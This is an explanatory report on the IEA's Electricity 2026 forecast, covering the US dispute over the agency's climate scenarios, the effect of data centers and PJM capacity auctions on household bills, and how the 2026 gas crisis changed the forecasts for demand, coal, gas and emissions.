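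Wright said many countries privately agreed with him, a claim nobody outside those conversations can check. Jonathan Elkind, a former US Energy Department official now at Columbia University, told Schonhardt that the vast majority of members would reject the idea that the IEA should ignore climate change.

For the first time since 2017, the meeting ended without a joint communiqué, which would have committed all the ministers to the same text. Hermans instead issued a chair's summary, her account of the discussion (IEA, 2026). According to the summary, a "large majority" of ministers stressed the importance of the energy transition and highlighted the move to net zero.

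Politico concluded that the United States had "succeeded" in removing climate change from the agency's main priorities, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA ‘erases’ climate* (2026). This is partly right, since climate change is not among the eight priorities in the summary and "net zero" appears only once. But in the same paragraph as that mention, ministers ask for continued work on renewables and emissions "in line with the IEA's current focus", which Wright had asked the agency to change.

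### Why the electricity forecast was a separate matter

*Electricity 2026* has a single forecast, which ends in 2030, and no net-zero 2050 case, although Wright said that week, "Every report has a net-zero 2050 case in it." Reuters, AFP and E&E News don't mention the report in their stories on the ministerial. Bloomberg's *US Renews Threat to Withdraw From IEA Over Climate Advocacy* (2026) traces the criticism of the agency to its long-term scenarios.

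Hermans's summary doesn't mention the report either, though it covers many of the same topics. Its wording suggests that these topics were less controversial than net zero. According to the summary, "a large majority" of ministers supported the passage on net zero, while "Ministers", without qualification, recognized the growth of electricity demand and the need to supply data centers, including by building power plants and grids faster. They also asked the IEA for frequent data on AI and better measurement of its energy use.

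In a commentary on the 2025 *World Energy Outlook*, the Institute for Energy Research called the results of an earlier change in the IEA's scenarios "unrealistic". A few months later, it used the demand forecast in *Electricity 2026* without questioning it. A forecast of fast-growing demand is useful both to people who want more gas plants and to those who want more solar farms.

Wright might still dislike some of the report's forecasts, including that renewables will supply about 90% of the growth in generation and that American coal power will fall by 6.3% a year. But those forecasts can be checked against later data, whereas his objection to the net-zero scenario is mainly that the IEA models it at all.

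### Members, money and scenarios by December 2026

Wright repeated the threat in September. "We're either going to reform the IEA or we will leave the IEA," he said in New York, adding that he strongly preferred reform (Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026)). His original deadline runs out around February 2027. The web pages of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) still list the United States as a member.

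The new Outlook came out on 19 November (Delgado and Arasu, 2026, *There is no going back 'to the way it was before'*). Birol had said in February that the agency hadn't yet thought about which scenarios to include, but it kept all three main ones from the year before. The Current Policies Scenario, which Wright had praised, appeared again with its own chapter (IEA, 2026, *The Current Policies Scenario*), and the net zero scenario, which he had wanted removed, also stayed.

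The net-zero scenario has become less optimistic. According to Evans, warming in it now reaches 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for decades before coming back down by 2100. The agency also added a case in which countries respond more strongly to the year's energy crisis, and oil and gas decline faster. So the 2026 edition hardly moved in the direction Wright had asked for.

The United States pays about $6 million a year in dues toward the IEA's $22 million budget, or 27%. Losing that money would hurt the agency, which may already be going without some of it. Two officials told Mathiesen and Munster in February that Washington was two years behind on its payments, which would come to about $12 million. Ministers noted the "growing role" of voluntary contributions from members, which could replace part of the money but would make the agency's income less predictable.

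In July 2025 the House Appropriations Committee also approved a bill whose accompanying report called for canceling the IEA's funding (Dabbs 2025, *House appropriators look to cancel funding for IEA*). The committee argued that the agency's shift toward climate work threatened US energy security. The agency replied that its commitment to energy security was "as strong as ever" (IENE, *House Republicans Move to Pull Funding for International Energy Agency*). Canceling the funding would have required some Democratic votes in the Senate.

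The 2027 budget is also unsettled. E&E News' *Committee OKs funding bill with Venezuelan oil, Gulf of Mexico amendments* reports that the House bill would end US contributions to several international climate and environment organizations. The House passed the bill on 15 July 2026, and a stopgap law keeps most spending near 2026 levels through 11 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026).

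The Trump administration wants to cut the account for dues to international organizations by 79%, to $292 million. The account covers more than 40 organizations, and the IEA's dues are only about 2% of the reduced amount, so the total doesn't show whether Washington will pay its IEA dues.

A US exit would probably affect the IEA's finances more than its electricity forecasts. The IEA already covers countries that aren't members, and anyone can use the EIA's American data. But the IEA would have less money for analysts and might have to stop producing some reports.

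### IEA reports as evidence in Washington

The clearest examples of US officials using the IEA's work predate *Electricity 2026* and concern gas. In 2024 the Biden administration cited IEA analysis when it paused decisions on new permits to export liquefied natural gas. At a Senate hearing, David Turk, then deputy energy secretary, also cited the agency's findings on falling gas demand. Republicans resented this, E&E News reports, and it helps explain why they care so much about scenarios that many other readers treat as background.

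*Electricity 2026* is less useful as evidence when a regulator is deciding on a power line or a data center. Those decisions require regional figures, and the report's main US forecast, demand growth of close to 2% a year, is a national average. Federal officials also have the EIA's more detailed monthly forecasts. The IEA's report is more useful for comparing the United States with other countries and for learning what foreign grid operators have tried. Those subjects matter to American utilities but rarely cause disputes in Congress, even in a year when household electricity bills became a campaign issue.

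## Electricity bills and who pays for new demand

Household electricity prices have risen faster than incomes since 2019 in many countries, including the United States. Data centers account for little of that rise so far. The clearest exception is PJM, the largest US grid operator, where forecasts of data center demand have added more than $6 billion a year to the cost of keeping enough power plants available. Some states now make data centers pay for a minimum amount of power for years, but the pledges that technology companies signed with the White House in 2026 are voluntary.

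### Prices and incomes since 2019

From 2019 to 2024, household electricity prices rose by 36% in the EU and 26% in the United States, according to the IEA. The net earnings of a couple with two incomes and two children rose by 25% in the EU and 23% in the United States. A European household that paid €100 a month in 2019 therefore paid €136 for the same electricity in 2024, €11 more than if its bill had risen with earnings. For an American household that started at $100, the difference was $3.

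Electricity's share of household spending fell slightly in the United States over those years, while it rose in Britain, Korea and many EU countries. These are averages, and the IEA notes that price increases usually burden poorer households more.

US household electricity prices rose by another 5% in 2025, to 17.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. By 2025 they were 32% higher than in 2019 nationwide, 68% higher in California and 47% higher in New York. The EU average was about 32 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first half of 2025.

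### What is in a bill

A household's bill pays for four main things:

- Energy is the electricity itself, including the fuel that power plants burn. Suppliers buy much of it on wholesale markets.
- Capacity payments go to power plants for being available when demand peaks, whether or not they end up running. Some markets, including Texas, don't have them.
- Network charges pay for transmission and distribution lines.
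- Taxes and levies include sales tax and, in many countries, the cost of supporting renewables.

In the EU, network charges made up 27% of the household electricity price in 2024, and taxes and levies made up 28% in early 2025. That leaves about 45% for energy and capacity.

According to *Electricity 2026*, network costs rose by 30% in the EU and 53% in Britain between 2019 and 2024, but their share of the price fell by one percentage point in both because other parts of the bill grew faster. The report's executive summary nonetheless describes network charges and taxes as a large and "often growing" share of bills.

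Taxes also make heat pumps less attractive, because EU households pay 2.2 times as much tax on electricity as on gas per unit of energy. Denmark has cut its electricity tax by 99% for 2026 and 2027. This lowers bills but will cost the state almost €2 billion, which taxpayers will cover.

Governments are also moving costs away from factories. Energy-intensive companies in the EU pay more than twice as much for electricity as their American competitors. Germany plans to subsidize half of the electricity consumption of about 2,000 companies for three years, to lower the price of that half to €50 per megawatt-hour. Starting in 2027, Britain will exempt more than 7,000 businesses from several levies.

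### How one data center can lower or raise everyone's rate

Suppose a small utility sells 1 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. Its power plants and lines cost $60 million a year no matter how much it sells, and fuel costs $60 per MWh. All customers pay the same rate, $120 per MWh. A data center operator then asks to buy 250,000 MWh a year, a steady draw of about 29 MW.

| | Plants and lines | Fuel | Electricity sold | Rate per MWh |
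|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $60 million | $60 million | 1 million MWh | $120 |
| It uses spare capacity | $60 million | $75 million | 1.25 million MWh | $108 |
| It needs $15 million a year of new plants and lines | $75 million | $75 million | 1.25 million MWh | $120 |
| It needs $30 million a year | $90 million | $75 million | 1.25 million MWh | $132 |
| The utility spends the $30 million, but the data center never opens | $90 million | $60 million | 1 million MWh | $150 |

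If the utility has spare capacity, the data center shares the fixed costs and everyone's rate falls by 10%. If the utility needs a lot of new equipment, the rate rises by 10%. Other customers do worst when the utility builds for a data center that never comes.

The example leaves out the wholesale market, where the most expensive plant needed to meet demand usually sets the price for all plants. If the new demand pushed that price up by $4 per MWh, the existing customers would pay $4 million more a year, even if the data center had paid for every new line.

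The IEA found in its April 2026 report on AI that data centers' steady demand helps spread fixed costs, since their average draw is typically 75% to 90% of their peak. Their oversized grid connections reduce this benefit, because a utility may build lines that stay partly unused for years.

### What studies of American prices have found

The average US retail electricity price, including prices paid by businesses, rose by 29% from 2019 to 2025, as Wiser, Barbose and colleagues (2026) report in *Retail Electricity Prices*. Most of this increase was general inflation. Utility Dive (2026), summarizing an update of the same research by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that prices were 3% higher than in 2019 after adjusting for inflation. Nearly all of that real increase came in 2025, when prices rose by 2.6%.

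Natural gas cost about 56% more in 2025 than in 2024, and the IEA considers this the main reason that US wholesale electricity prices rose by around 30%. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, also lists wildfires, storms and the replacement of old grid equipment among the causes of higher prices.

Several studies have found that fast-growing demand generally didn't coincide with higher prices. The IEA compared changes in demand and inflation-adjusted prices from 2019 to 2024 and found only a weak relationship. American states with more demand growth generally didn't have larger price increases. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) lists gas prices and spending on distribution lines among the key drivers of price changes since 2021. Elsewhere, Rhodium Group writes that growing demand has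 coincided with lower prices nationally because it makes better use of existing plants and lines, as in the second row of the table.

Charles River Associates, in *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026), disputes that fast-rising electricity rates are a broad national trend. It finds that large increases in a few areas pull up the average, and it attributes the increases in New York and New England to higher wholesale prices.

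By contrast, a Georgia Tech working paper cited in E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) found a small average increase in rates in some US counties after the first data center arrived. E3, also a consultancy, thinks more research is needed before applying that result to today's much larger clusters.

Traders in Texas didn't seem to expect data centers to cause a lasting price increase. In March 2026, prices for electricity contracts through 2030 were fairly flat apart from seasonal swings, even though the state's queue of large customers was growing enormously. Traders may expect new solar farms and batteries to keep up with demand, or they may doubt that most of the data centers will be built. The IEA warns against treating the flat prices as proof that data centers will have no effect.

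### PJM's capacity auctions

For each capacity auction, PJM forecasts peak demand in a future year running from June to May and adds a reserve. It then accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity to meet that total. All accepted plants receive the same price.

| Auction | Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Total cost | Part attributed to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 2024/25 | $29 | – | – |
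| July 2024 | 2025/26 | $270 | $14.7 billion | about $9.6 billion |
| July 2025 | 2026/27 | $329 (capped) | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| December 2025 | 2027/28 | $333 (capped) | $16.4 billion | at least $6.2 billion |
| July 2026 | 2028/29 | $325 (capped) | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The prices are from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The attributions come from Monitoring Analytics, the company that independently monitors PJM's markets. BTW Media reports its total for the last four auctions as $29.4 billion, or 46% of the cost. (The $9.6 billion is what remains after subtracting the other three figures, so it is approximate.)

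Much of this money is for data centers that don't exist yet. The $6.2 billion in the December 2025 auction covers only unbuilt data centers that could open by the delivery year, according to Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction*. PJM's forecast of peak demand had risen by 5,250 MW since the previous auction, and PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 MW of that to data centers. That data center demand equals less than 4% of the capacity PJM bought, but it could still have a large effect on cost because few new plants were available and a higher price applies to all the capacity in the auction.

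For a household that needs 2 kilowatts at peak times, capacity costs about $20 a month at the $325 price, compared with less than $2 at $29. If the household uses 10,000 kWh a year at the average US price, its whole bill is about $145 a month. The rise in the capacity price from $29 to $270 would add about 10% to that bill, and the next rise, to $329, would add only about 2.5%. PJM estimated that the July 2025 auction would raise some customers' bills by 1.5% to 5%, according to Energy Central's *PJM's latest capacity auction*. That estimate understates the full effect of high capacity prices because it leaves out the much larger jump a year earlier.

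Data centers' 38% share of the latest auction would cost this household at most $7.50 a month. The actual amount is probably lower, because the monitor's figure includes capacity that data centers will pay for themselves. Many suppliers also own power plants or have long-term contracts, so they don't pay the auction price for all their capacity.

Data centers are only one reason for the high prices. PJM has also been slow to connect new plants, and it changed its rules to give some gas plants less credit for reliability. The IEA notes that the monitor also criticized PJM for introducing a new auction design before fully testing it.

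Because of the price cap, auction prices understate the shortage. Without the cap, the December 2025 auction would have ended at $529, according to PA Environment Digest (2026), and the total would have been about $26 billion if PJM had bought the same amount. The small price drop in July 2026 doesn't show that the shortage eased, because the cap itself had fallen by 2.5%.

Customers have paid higher prices, which should attract new power plants but so far have attracted few. The July 2026 auction left PJM short of its reliability target and secured only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades. PJM (2026) still expects a reserve margin of 14.7%, so it can probably meet demand, but with a higher risk of outages than its standard allows.

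New Jersey found that investors hesitate because they don't know how many data centers will come or how PJM will change its market. The Electric Power Supply Association, which represents power producers, told Utility Dive that companies have proposed tens of gigawatts of projects but face barriers to building them.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from timing. The IEA's comparison of states ends in 2024, so it doesn't capture the effect on bills of PJM's $270 price, which took effect in June 2025, or of the prices from the two latest auctions, which take effect in June 2027 and June 2028.

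The studies also measure different things. Capacity is only one part of a bill, so its price can rise elevenfold while the whole bill rises by perhaps a tenth. A national average makes the effect look smaller still, because it includes regions with spare power plants. Even a state average can hide what happens around a single cluster of data centers.

A correlation between demand and prices is also hard to interpret because prices can affect demand. Companies may build data centers where electricity is cheap, which would make data centers appear to lower prices. In Europe, high prices probably caused some of the fall in demand. The monitor's method avoids this problem by comparing the auction's cost with and without data centers, but it depends on PJM's forecasts, which may include duplicate requests. PJM has already lowered its near-term forecast for 2026.

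The evidence from before 2025 is therefore a poor guide to PJM's region today. The older studies mostly cover modest demand growth in systems with spare capacity, while PJM now has fast growth and a capacity shortage. The IEA's statement that data centers "do not necessarily raise electricity prices" is a fair global summary, but it would offer little reassurance to households in New Jersey, which is in PJM's region.

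The latest state figures don't show how much of the recent increase is due to data centers. The supply portion of household electricity bills in Pennsylvania, which is in PJM's region, rose by 15% in 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Independent Fiscal Office's *Pennsylvania Electricity Update* (2026). The office mainly blames wholesale energy costs, which also depend on gas prices.

### Making data centers pay

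Regulators and utilities in 24 US states have approved or proposed special terms for large customers. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia's data center cluster, proposed requiring these customers to commit for 14 years to paying at least 60% of the generation costs and 85% of the network costs of the power they request, even if they use less.

In the earlier example, suppose $18 million of the $30 million a year is for generation and $12 million is for lines. If the data center never opened, its owner would still owe $21 million a year, so other customers' rate would rise to $129 instead of $150. This protects them well, but not completely, and many power plants and lines take longer than 14 years to pay off.

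Virginia's regulators approved Dominion's new rate class in 2025, though *Electricity 2026* still describes its terms as a proposal. The class takes effect in January 2027 and applies to customers above 25 MW whose demand is fairly steady. The IEA reports that it includes minimum charges, exit fees and long-term commitments.

ComEd, the utility that serves Chicago, charges a refundable deposit of $1 million for data center requests of 50 MW or more. That may deter a speculator with no customer and little money, but it is very little for a large technology company, since a 50 MW AI data center could earn $500 million or more a year. If the deposit is the same for a 500 MW request, it is only $2,000 per megawatt.

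Hydro-Québec has proposed a simpler approach, which is to charge data centers above 5 MW about twice the rate large customers pay now. This would protect other customers even if the utility underestimated the cost of new lines, but it could drive away data centers that would have lowered everyone's rate.

In 2026 several large technology companies signed a White House pledge to keep their infrastructure costs off household bills, for example by paying for grid upgrades or new power plants. Microsoft made a similar commitment of its own. The White House pledge isn't binding, and few states have passed laws requiring data centers to cover their full costs. Georgia's legislature considered a ban on passing such costs to other customers but dropped it in favor of looser protections.

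The IEA thinks the new terms should reduce utilities' risk but is less sure how well they protect households. The terms may not cover lines that utilities built before the rules took effect. Minimum payments also can't stop a data center from raising wholesale or capacity prices, which is where the costs in PJM have appeared.

Monitoring Analytics wants new data centers to bring their own generation, or PJM to buy capacity for them separately through 15-year contracts, so that existing customers no longer pay a higher auction price because of them. PJM has begun matching large customers with companies that could build plants for them, and in July it planned a "backstop" purchase to cover part of the shortage. It said it would divide the cost according to the states' preferences, so state governments will influence how much households pay.

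Data centers could also avoid some of these costs by using less power at peak times. The IEA calculates that existing power systems could accommodate all the data centers it expects by 2035 if they were flexible for 0.1% to 1% of the hours in a year. That would be close to the cheapest case in the example, where the utility needs no new plants.

### A cap with support from both parties

The IEA reports that communities now oppose data centers over electricity prices as well as jobs and the environment. The Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states, Republicans and Democrats, agree on little else about energy, but according to PJM's *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (2026), they all supported extending the price cap.

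A price cap lowers bills without new spending, but it doesn't add power plants, and investors who expect politicians to limit prices may build fewer of them. The extension covers only one more auction, which PJM has scheduled for December 2026. Unless regulators approve another extension, households could face uncapped capacity prices from June 2030.

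## The gas crisis of 2026 and the revised forecasts

War in the Middle East began to disrupt gas shipments a month after *Electricity 2026* came out. Power prices jumped in Europe and Japan, and several countries burned more coal. But the IEA barely changed its demand forecast. In July it expected world electricity use to grow by 3.6% in 2026, the same as the average annual rate it had forecast in February for the years to 2030, and by 3.8% in 2027. The report's forecasts for gas, coal and emissions have been less accurate.

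### A fifth of the world's liquefied gas

Cooling natural gas to about −162°C turns it into liquefied natural gas (LNG), which exporters can ship across oceans. About 20% of the world's LNG, mostly from Qatar, passes through the Strait of Hormuz between Iran and Oman. The conflict between the United States and Iran has led to regular blockages of the strait since March, according to The Jordan Times' *Coal-fired power generation rising globally on Mideast war* (2026). Evans reports that the crisis was continuing in early December.

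New export plants, particularly in North America, replaced some of the lost gas, but prices still reached their highest level since the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023. In early August gas cost around $20 per million British thermal units in Europe and more than $21 in East Asia, almost twice as much as before the war, according to Gas Outlook's *Renewables surpass coal in global power sector* (2026). Countries that had never bought Gulf gas also paid more, because LNG tankers can change destination and European and Asian buyers bid for the same cargoes.

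### How gas prices raise power prices

A gas plant that turns half of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about 6.8 MMBtu of gas per megawatt-hour. Its fuel costs $68 per megawatt-hour when gas is $10 per MMBtu and $136 when gas is $20.

That cost matters most in the hours when gas plants are the most expensive ones needed and so set the market price. Suppose this happens in a quarter of the hours, and the average price in the other hours stays at $50. If gas doubles from $10 to $20, the average power price rises from $54.50 to $71.50, or 31%. Wind and nuclear plants then earn more in the gas-priced hours although their own costs haven't changed. (Real markets are messier, partly because owners of hydropower dams and batteries also charge more when gas is expensive.)

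The effect on wholesale prices varied by country. The IEA found that in the second quarter of 2026 they were more than 30% higher than a year earlier in the EU and Japan, less than 10% higher in India, and about the same in the United States. American power plants burn domestic gas, and export terminals can liquefy only some of it, so high prices abroad have a limited effect at home.

In Australia, prices were about 45% lower than a year earlier. The IEA credits strong renewable output and new batteries, which reduced the need for gas plants when demand peaked. The 45% drop covers only one quarter, and Gas Outlook gives a drop of 30% for the first half of the year.

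Expensive gas also makes batteries more profitable, because it raises evening prices more than midday prices, when solar power is plentiful. During the European heatwaves in June, the gap between the midday low and the evening peak reached $600 per megawatt-hour in several markets. If the midday price was near zero, the 200 MW battery in the earlier example would have earned about $408,000 on such an evening, nearly five times as much as in that example.

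Spanish wholesale electricity prices were negative in 17% of hours in the first half of 2026, up from 10% a year earlier, even though Europe was paying crisis prices for gas. In Sweden and Finland, the share fell from around 6% to 2% as producers and customers became more flexible.

### More coal in some countries, less electricity in others

Almost no coal passes through the Strait of Hormuz. But when gas is expensive, a utility that owns both gas and coal plants can save money by running the coal plants more. Coal use rose for this reason in Europe, Japan and Korea, according to the IEA's *Global coal demand set to increase this year amid Middle East conflict* (2026). A country can only do this if it has spare coal plants, so Britain, which closed its last one in 2024, can't.

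European power plants also pay for the carbon dioxide they emit, which normally favors gas because a coal plant emits roughly 0.55 tonnes more per megawatt-hour. If gas rises from $10 to $20 per MMBtu, a gas plant's fuel cost rises by $68 per megawatt-hour, and the carbon price would have to rise by about $124 a tonne to offset that.

The switch to coal in Europe is probably temporary. The IEA expects renewable output in the EU to grow by more than demand in 2026 and 2027, so total fossil fuel generation should keep falling.

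Pakistan and Bangladesh had fewer options. Both depend on imported LNG and are much more sensitive to its price than rich countries are. The IEA reports that high costs and supply disruptions reduced their electricity use. Unlike an efficiency gain, this kind of fall in demand means that people and factories go without some of the power they want.

In India, gas plants generated about 15% less in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier and more than 40% less than in the first half of 2024. India produces around 70% of the gas its power plants burn, but LNG importers cut deliveries, which mainly affected industry and factories that run their own gas plants. Gas supplies so little of India's power that the decline hardly affected the national total.

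### July's forecast beside February's

The February column below gives yearly averages for 2026 to 2030. The last column shows how fast each item would have to change from 2027 on to reach the 2030 level forecast in February, if the July forecast for 2026 is right.

| | February, average per year | July, for 2026 | July, for 2027 | Needed per year, 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World demand | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
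| China | 4.9% | 5.5% | – | 4.8% |
| India | 6.4% | 7% | – | 6.3% |
| United States | 1.9% | close to 2% | – | 1.9% |
| European Union | 2.3% | 2% | – | 2.4% |
| Renewable generation | 8.4% | more than 8% | share reaches 37% | about 8.5% |
| Nuclear generation | 2.8% | slower than the 1.2% of 2025 | more than 4% | about 3.3% |
| Gas generation | 2.6% | about 0 | rebounds | 3.2% |
| Coal generation | −0.9% | about +1.3% | falls | −1.4% |
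| Power sector emissions | −0.4% | +1% | about 0 | −0.7% |

The 1.3% figure for coal is estimated from the emissions forecast. A 1% rise in emissions is about 140 million tonnes. If gas output is flat, coal plants would have to generate about 140 TWh more to emit that much, or slightly less if oil plants account for some of the increase.

The February forecast had gas generation rising by an average of 185 TWh a year and coal generation falling by 95 TWh. In 2026, gas generation is flat and coal generation rises by about 140 TWh. Most of the extra coal power therefore replaces growth in gas power that didn't happen. Weather also led coal and oil plants to run more in the first half of the year.

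The IEA was already too optimistic about emissions before the war. In July 2025 it forecast that power sector emissions would fall slightly in 2026.

Renewables should still pass coal by a wide margin in 2026. They generated 26 TWh less than coal in 2025, by the IEA's count. They are expected to add at least 860 TWh, so coal power would have to grow by almost 8% to stay ahead.

Solar growth is on track with the forecast, but wind and hydropower are behind. Solar accounts for about 600 TWh of the 860 TWh increase in renewable generation. If total renewable growth is between 8% and 8.5%, wind, hydropower and bioenergy together add 260 to 310 TWh, well below the 450 TWh a year they need to average to meet the forecast. They would then have to add about 500 TWh a year from 2027 to 2030, more than in either 2024 or 2025.

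### Why the 2025 total changed

The IEA's July update raised its figure for world electricity demand in 2025 from 28,200 to 28,600 TWh. The IEA says only that the update has newer data for that year.

That can't be the whole reason, because world growth stayed at 3%. The IEA raised its growth estimates from 5.1% to 5.2% for China and from 1.4% to 1.6% for India, but those changes add up to less than 15 TWh, so most of the revision must come from changes to the figures for 2024 or earlier. National statistics offices often revise past years, and the IEA could also have changed what it counts as demand, as it did in February. The IEA doesn't explain which in its summary or announcement.

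The revision also affects how to check the February forecast later. The IEA now expects demand of 30,700 TWh in 2027, about 460 TWh above the February path, but most of that difference comes from the higher starting point. It expects growth of 7.5% over the two years, compared with 7.2% on the February path.

If demand grows exactly as the IEA forecast in February, it will reach about 34,100 TWh in 2030 on the new basis instead of 33,600. Comparing the two totals would make the forecast look 1.4% too low even though the growth forecast was right, so the growth rate is a better test.

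### Growth outside China

At the new growth rate, China's electricity demand rises by about 530 TWh in 2026, slightly more than half of the world increase. Manufacturing and electric vehicle charging account for much of the upward revision. So far, then, Chinese overcapacity hasn't caused the reduction in demand that could have undermined the February forecast.

Demand in the rest of the world grows by about 2.6%, up from 1.9% in 2025 and close to the 2.8% a year needed to meet the February forecast. But much of the improvement comes from India, where growth rebounds after the early monsoon of 2025. Without China and India, growth rises only from about 1.9% to 2.2%, below the 2.5% needed.

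### Heat and El Niño

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years, raises global temperatures and shifts rainfall. The IEA warned in July that a stronger El Niño than expected could increase demand for cooling while reducing hydropower and wind output, especially in Latin America and Southeast Asia. Coal and gas plants would then have to supply more electricity.

Extreme weather, including heat, accounted for about a fifth of the growth in electricity demand in 2024, or 0.9 percentage points. The same effect today would add about 250 TWh to demand. If coal and gas plants each supplied half of that, power sector emissions would rise by about 1.3%, more than the increase the IEA expects in 2026. A dry year could raise emissions further. Europe's hydropower shortfall in 2025 was 75 TWh, and replacing that much hydropower in Latin America or Asia would raise emissions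 by another 0.4%.

El Niño could reverse India's 2025 conditions, because it often weakens the monsoon. A weaker monsoon means more air conditioning, more irrigation pumping and less water for hydropower. El Niño events tend to peak around the end of the year, so much of the effect on cooling may come in 2027.

The weather had already raised demand in the EU and the United States in 2026, so that year's growth probably overstates the underlying trend slightly.

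### What the November Outlook adds

The Stated Policies Scenario in *World Energy Outlook 2026* is mostly close to the February forecast. This doesn't directly confirm the February numbers, because the outlook has scenarios instead of a forecast, but a large difference would have been a warning sign.

Evans reports that the main scenarios changed little from the year before despite the gas crisis. In the 2025 edition, electricity demand grows by almost 1,000 TWh a year to 2035, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2025*. The February forecast is for growth of 1,080 TWh a year to 2030. Both can be right if growth slows to around 920 TWh a year in the early 2030s. Otherwise, the February figure is somewhat high.

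EcoPortal's *ECO-Lógica* (2026) also gives new figures for renewables, which rise from 33% of generation in 2025 to 50% in 2035. Linear interpolation gives 41.5% in 2030, almost the same as the 42% in the February forecast.

Electricity's share of energy use rises from 23% to 29% over the same decade. EcoPortal describes this as household energy, but *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035* (Das, 2026) gives the same 23% for all final energy use, which makes more sense. In February the IEA forecast that the share would rise from 21% to 24% in five years. The levels differ, perhaps because the definitions changed, but the pace is the same.

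EconoTimes' *Building Cooling Needs Are Overtaking Heating Needs, IEA Says* (2026) reports a 1,700 TWh increase in electricity demand for cooling by 2035. That is about 170 TWh a year, or roughly 17% of the growth in electricity demand if total demand grows by 1,000 TWh a year. It is close to the February forecast, in which cooling and heat pumps together add about 160 TWh a year.

The agency also modeled stronger, longer and more frequent heatwaves, which would add another 700 TWh of demand by 2035. Spread over ten years, that would raise demand each year by as much as all data centers did in 2025. Air conditioner use could grow much further, because 85% of households in emerging economies outside China are exposed to high temperatures, and fewer than 20% of those have an air conditioner.

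The Outlook forecasts faster growth in US electricity demand than the February report did. Demand will rise by more than 1,000 TWh between 2025 and 2035, or at least 100 TWh a year, compared with 85 TWh a year in the February forecast. Data centers account for around 60% of the increase.

The figures for grid investment are harder to reconcile. EcoPortal reports that it has to rise by 75% to $580 billion a year until 2035, which implies a starting point of about $330 billion. The world spent nearly $450 billion in 2025, so the Outlook may be comparing averages over whole decades. The target is close to February's $600 billion, but the 75% increase isn't comparable with February's 50%.

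### Will the crisis speed up electrification?

Fatih Birol told Evans that the crisis is "turbocharging" electrification because countries want to depend less on imported fuel. A driver who switches to an electric car no longer needs gasoline, and the power can come from local wind, sun or coal. EcoPortal cites the use of local coal as one reason to doubt that greater energy security will always reduce emissions.

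In September the IEA calculated that cost-effective technologies could raise electricity's share of final energy use to about 35% by 2035, six percentage points above the Outlook's 29%. At today's level of energy use, that difference would be around 7,000 TWh a year, more than the whole increase in the February forecast. The real difference would be smaller, since electric motors and heat pumps need less energy than the equipment they replace. Countries at the COP31 climate talks in November failed to adopt 35% as a goal.

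The near-term forecasts show little sign of a surge. The IEA expects demand to grow slightly more slowly in 2026 than the 3.7% it forecast a year earlier, before the crisis. Slower growth is to be expected at first, because high prices reduce electricity use immediately, while people replace cars and boilers over many years.

### Which February forecasts are holding

The demand forecast has held up so far. The July figure for 2026 is still a forecast, and the IEA's July forecasts for the current year were 0.4 points too low in 2024 and 0.3 points too high in 2025. An error of up to 0.4 points either way would put 2026 growth between 3.2% and 4%. Even at 3.2%, demand would only have to grow by about 3.7% a year afterwards to reach the February forecast for 2030.

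The forecasts that renewables will overtake coal and that solar will add 600 TWh a year also look likely to hold for 2026. The forecast for the EU is slipping slightly, and nuclear power will meet its forecast only if 2027 is as strong as the IEA expects.

The forecast for gas power has slipped the most. After a flat 2026, gas power would have to grow by 3.2% a year to meet it, more than twice its average rate over the past five years. The IEA expects a rebound in 2027, but it made that forecast when it described the loss of LNG as temporary. The strait was still disrupted more than four months later. If gas power stayed at its 2025 level until 2030 and coal plants supplied all the missing electricity, emissions would be about 2% higher than in 2025 instead of slightly lower. Additional solar and wind power could supply some of that electricity instead.

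Evans reports that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. This could be true even if power plants emit more in 2026, because the total also includes emissions from fuel burned in vehicles, buildings and factories. A plateau in power sector emissions is still plausible, but to achieve the small decline forecast in February, they would now have to fall by about 0.9% a year from 2028 to 2030.

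It is too early to test the forecasts for the end of the decade, including coal's return to its 2021 level, low-emissions sources supplying half of all electricity, and most of the growth from European transport. The estimate that 1,200 to 1,600 GW of waiting projects could fit onto existing grids is even harder to check, because it describes what operators could do, and they may not try.
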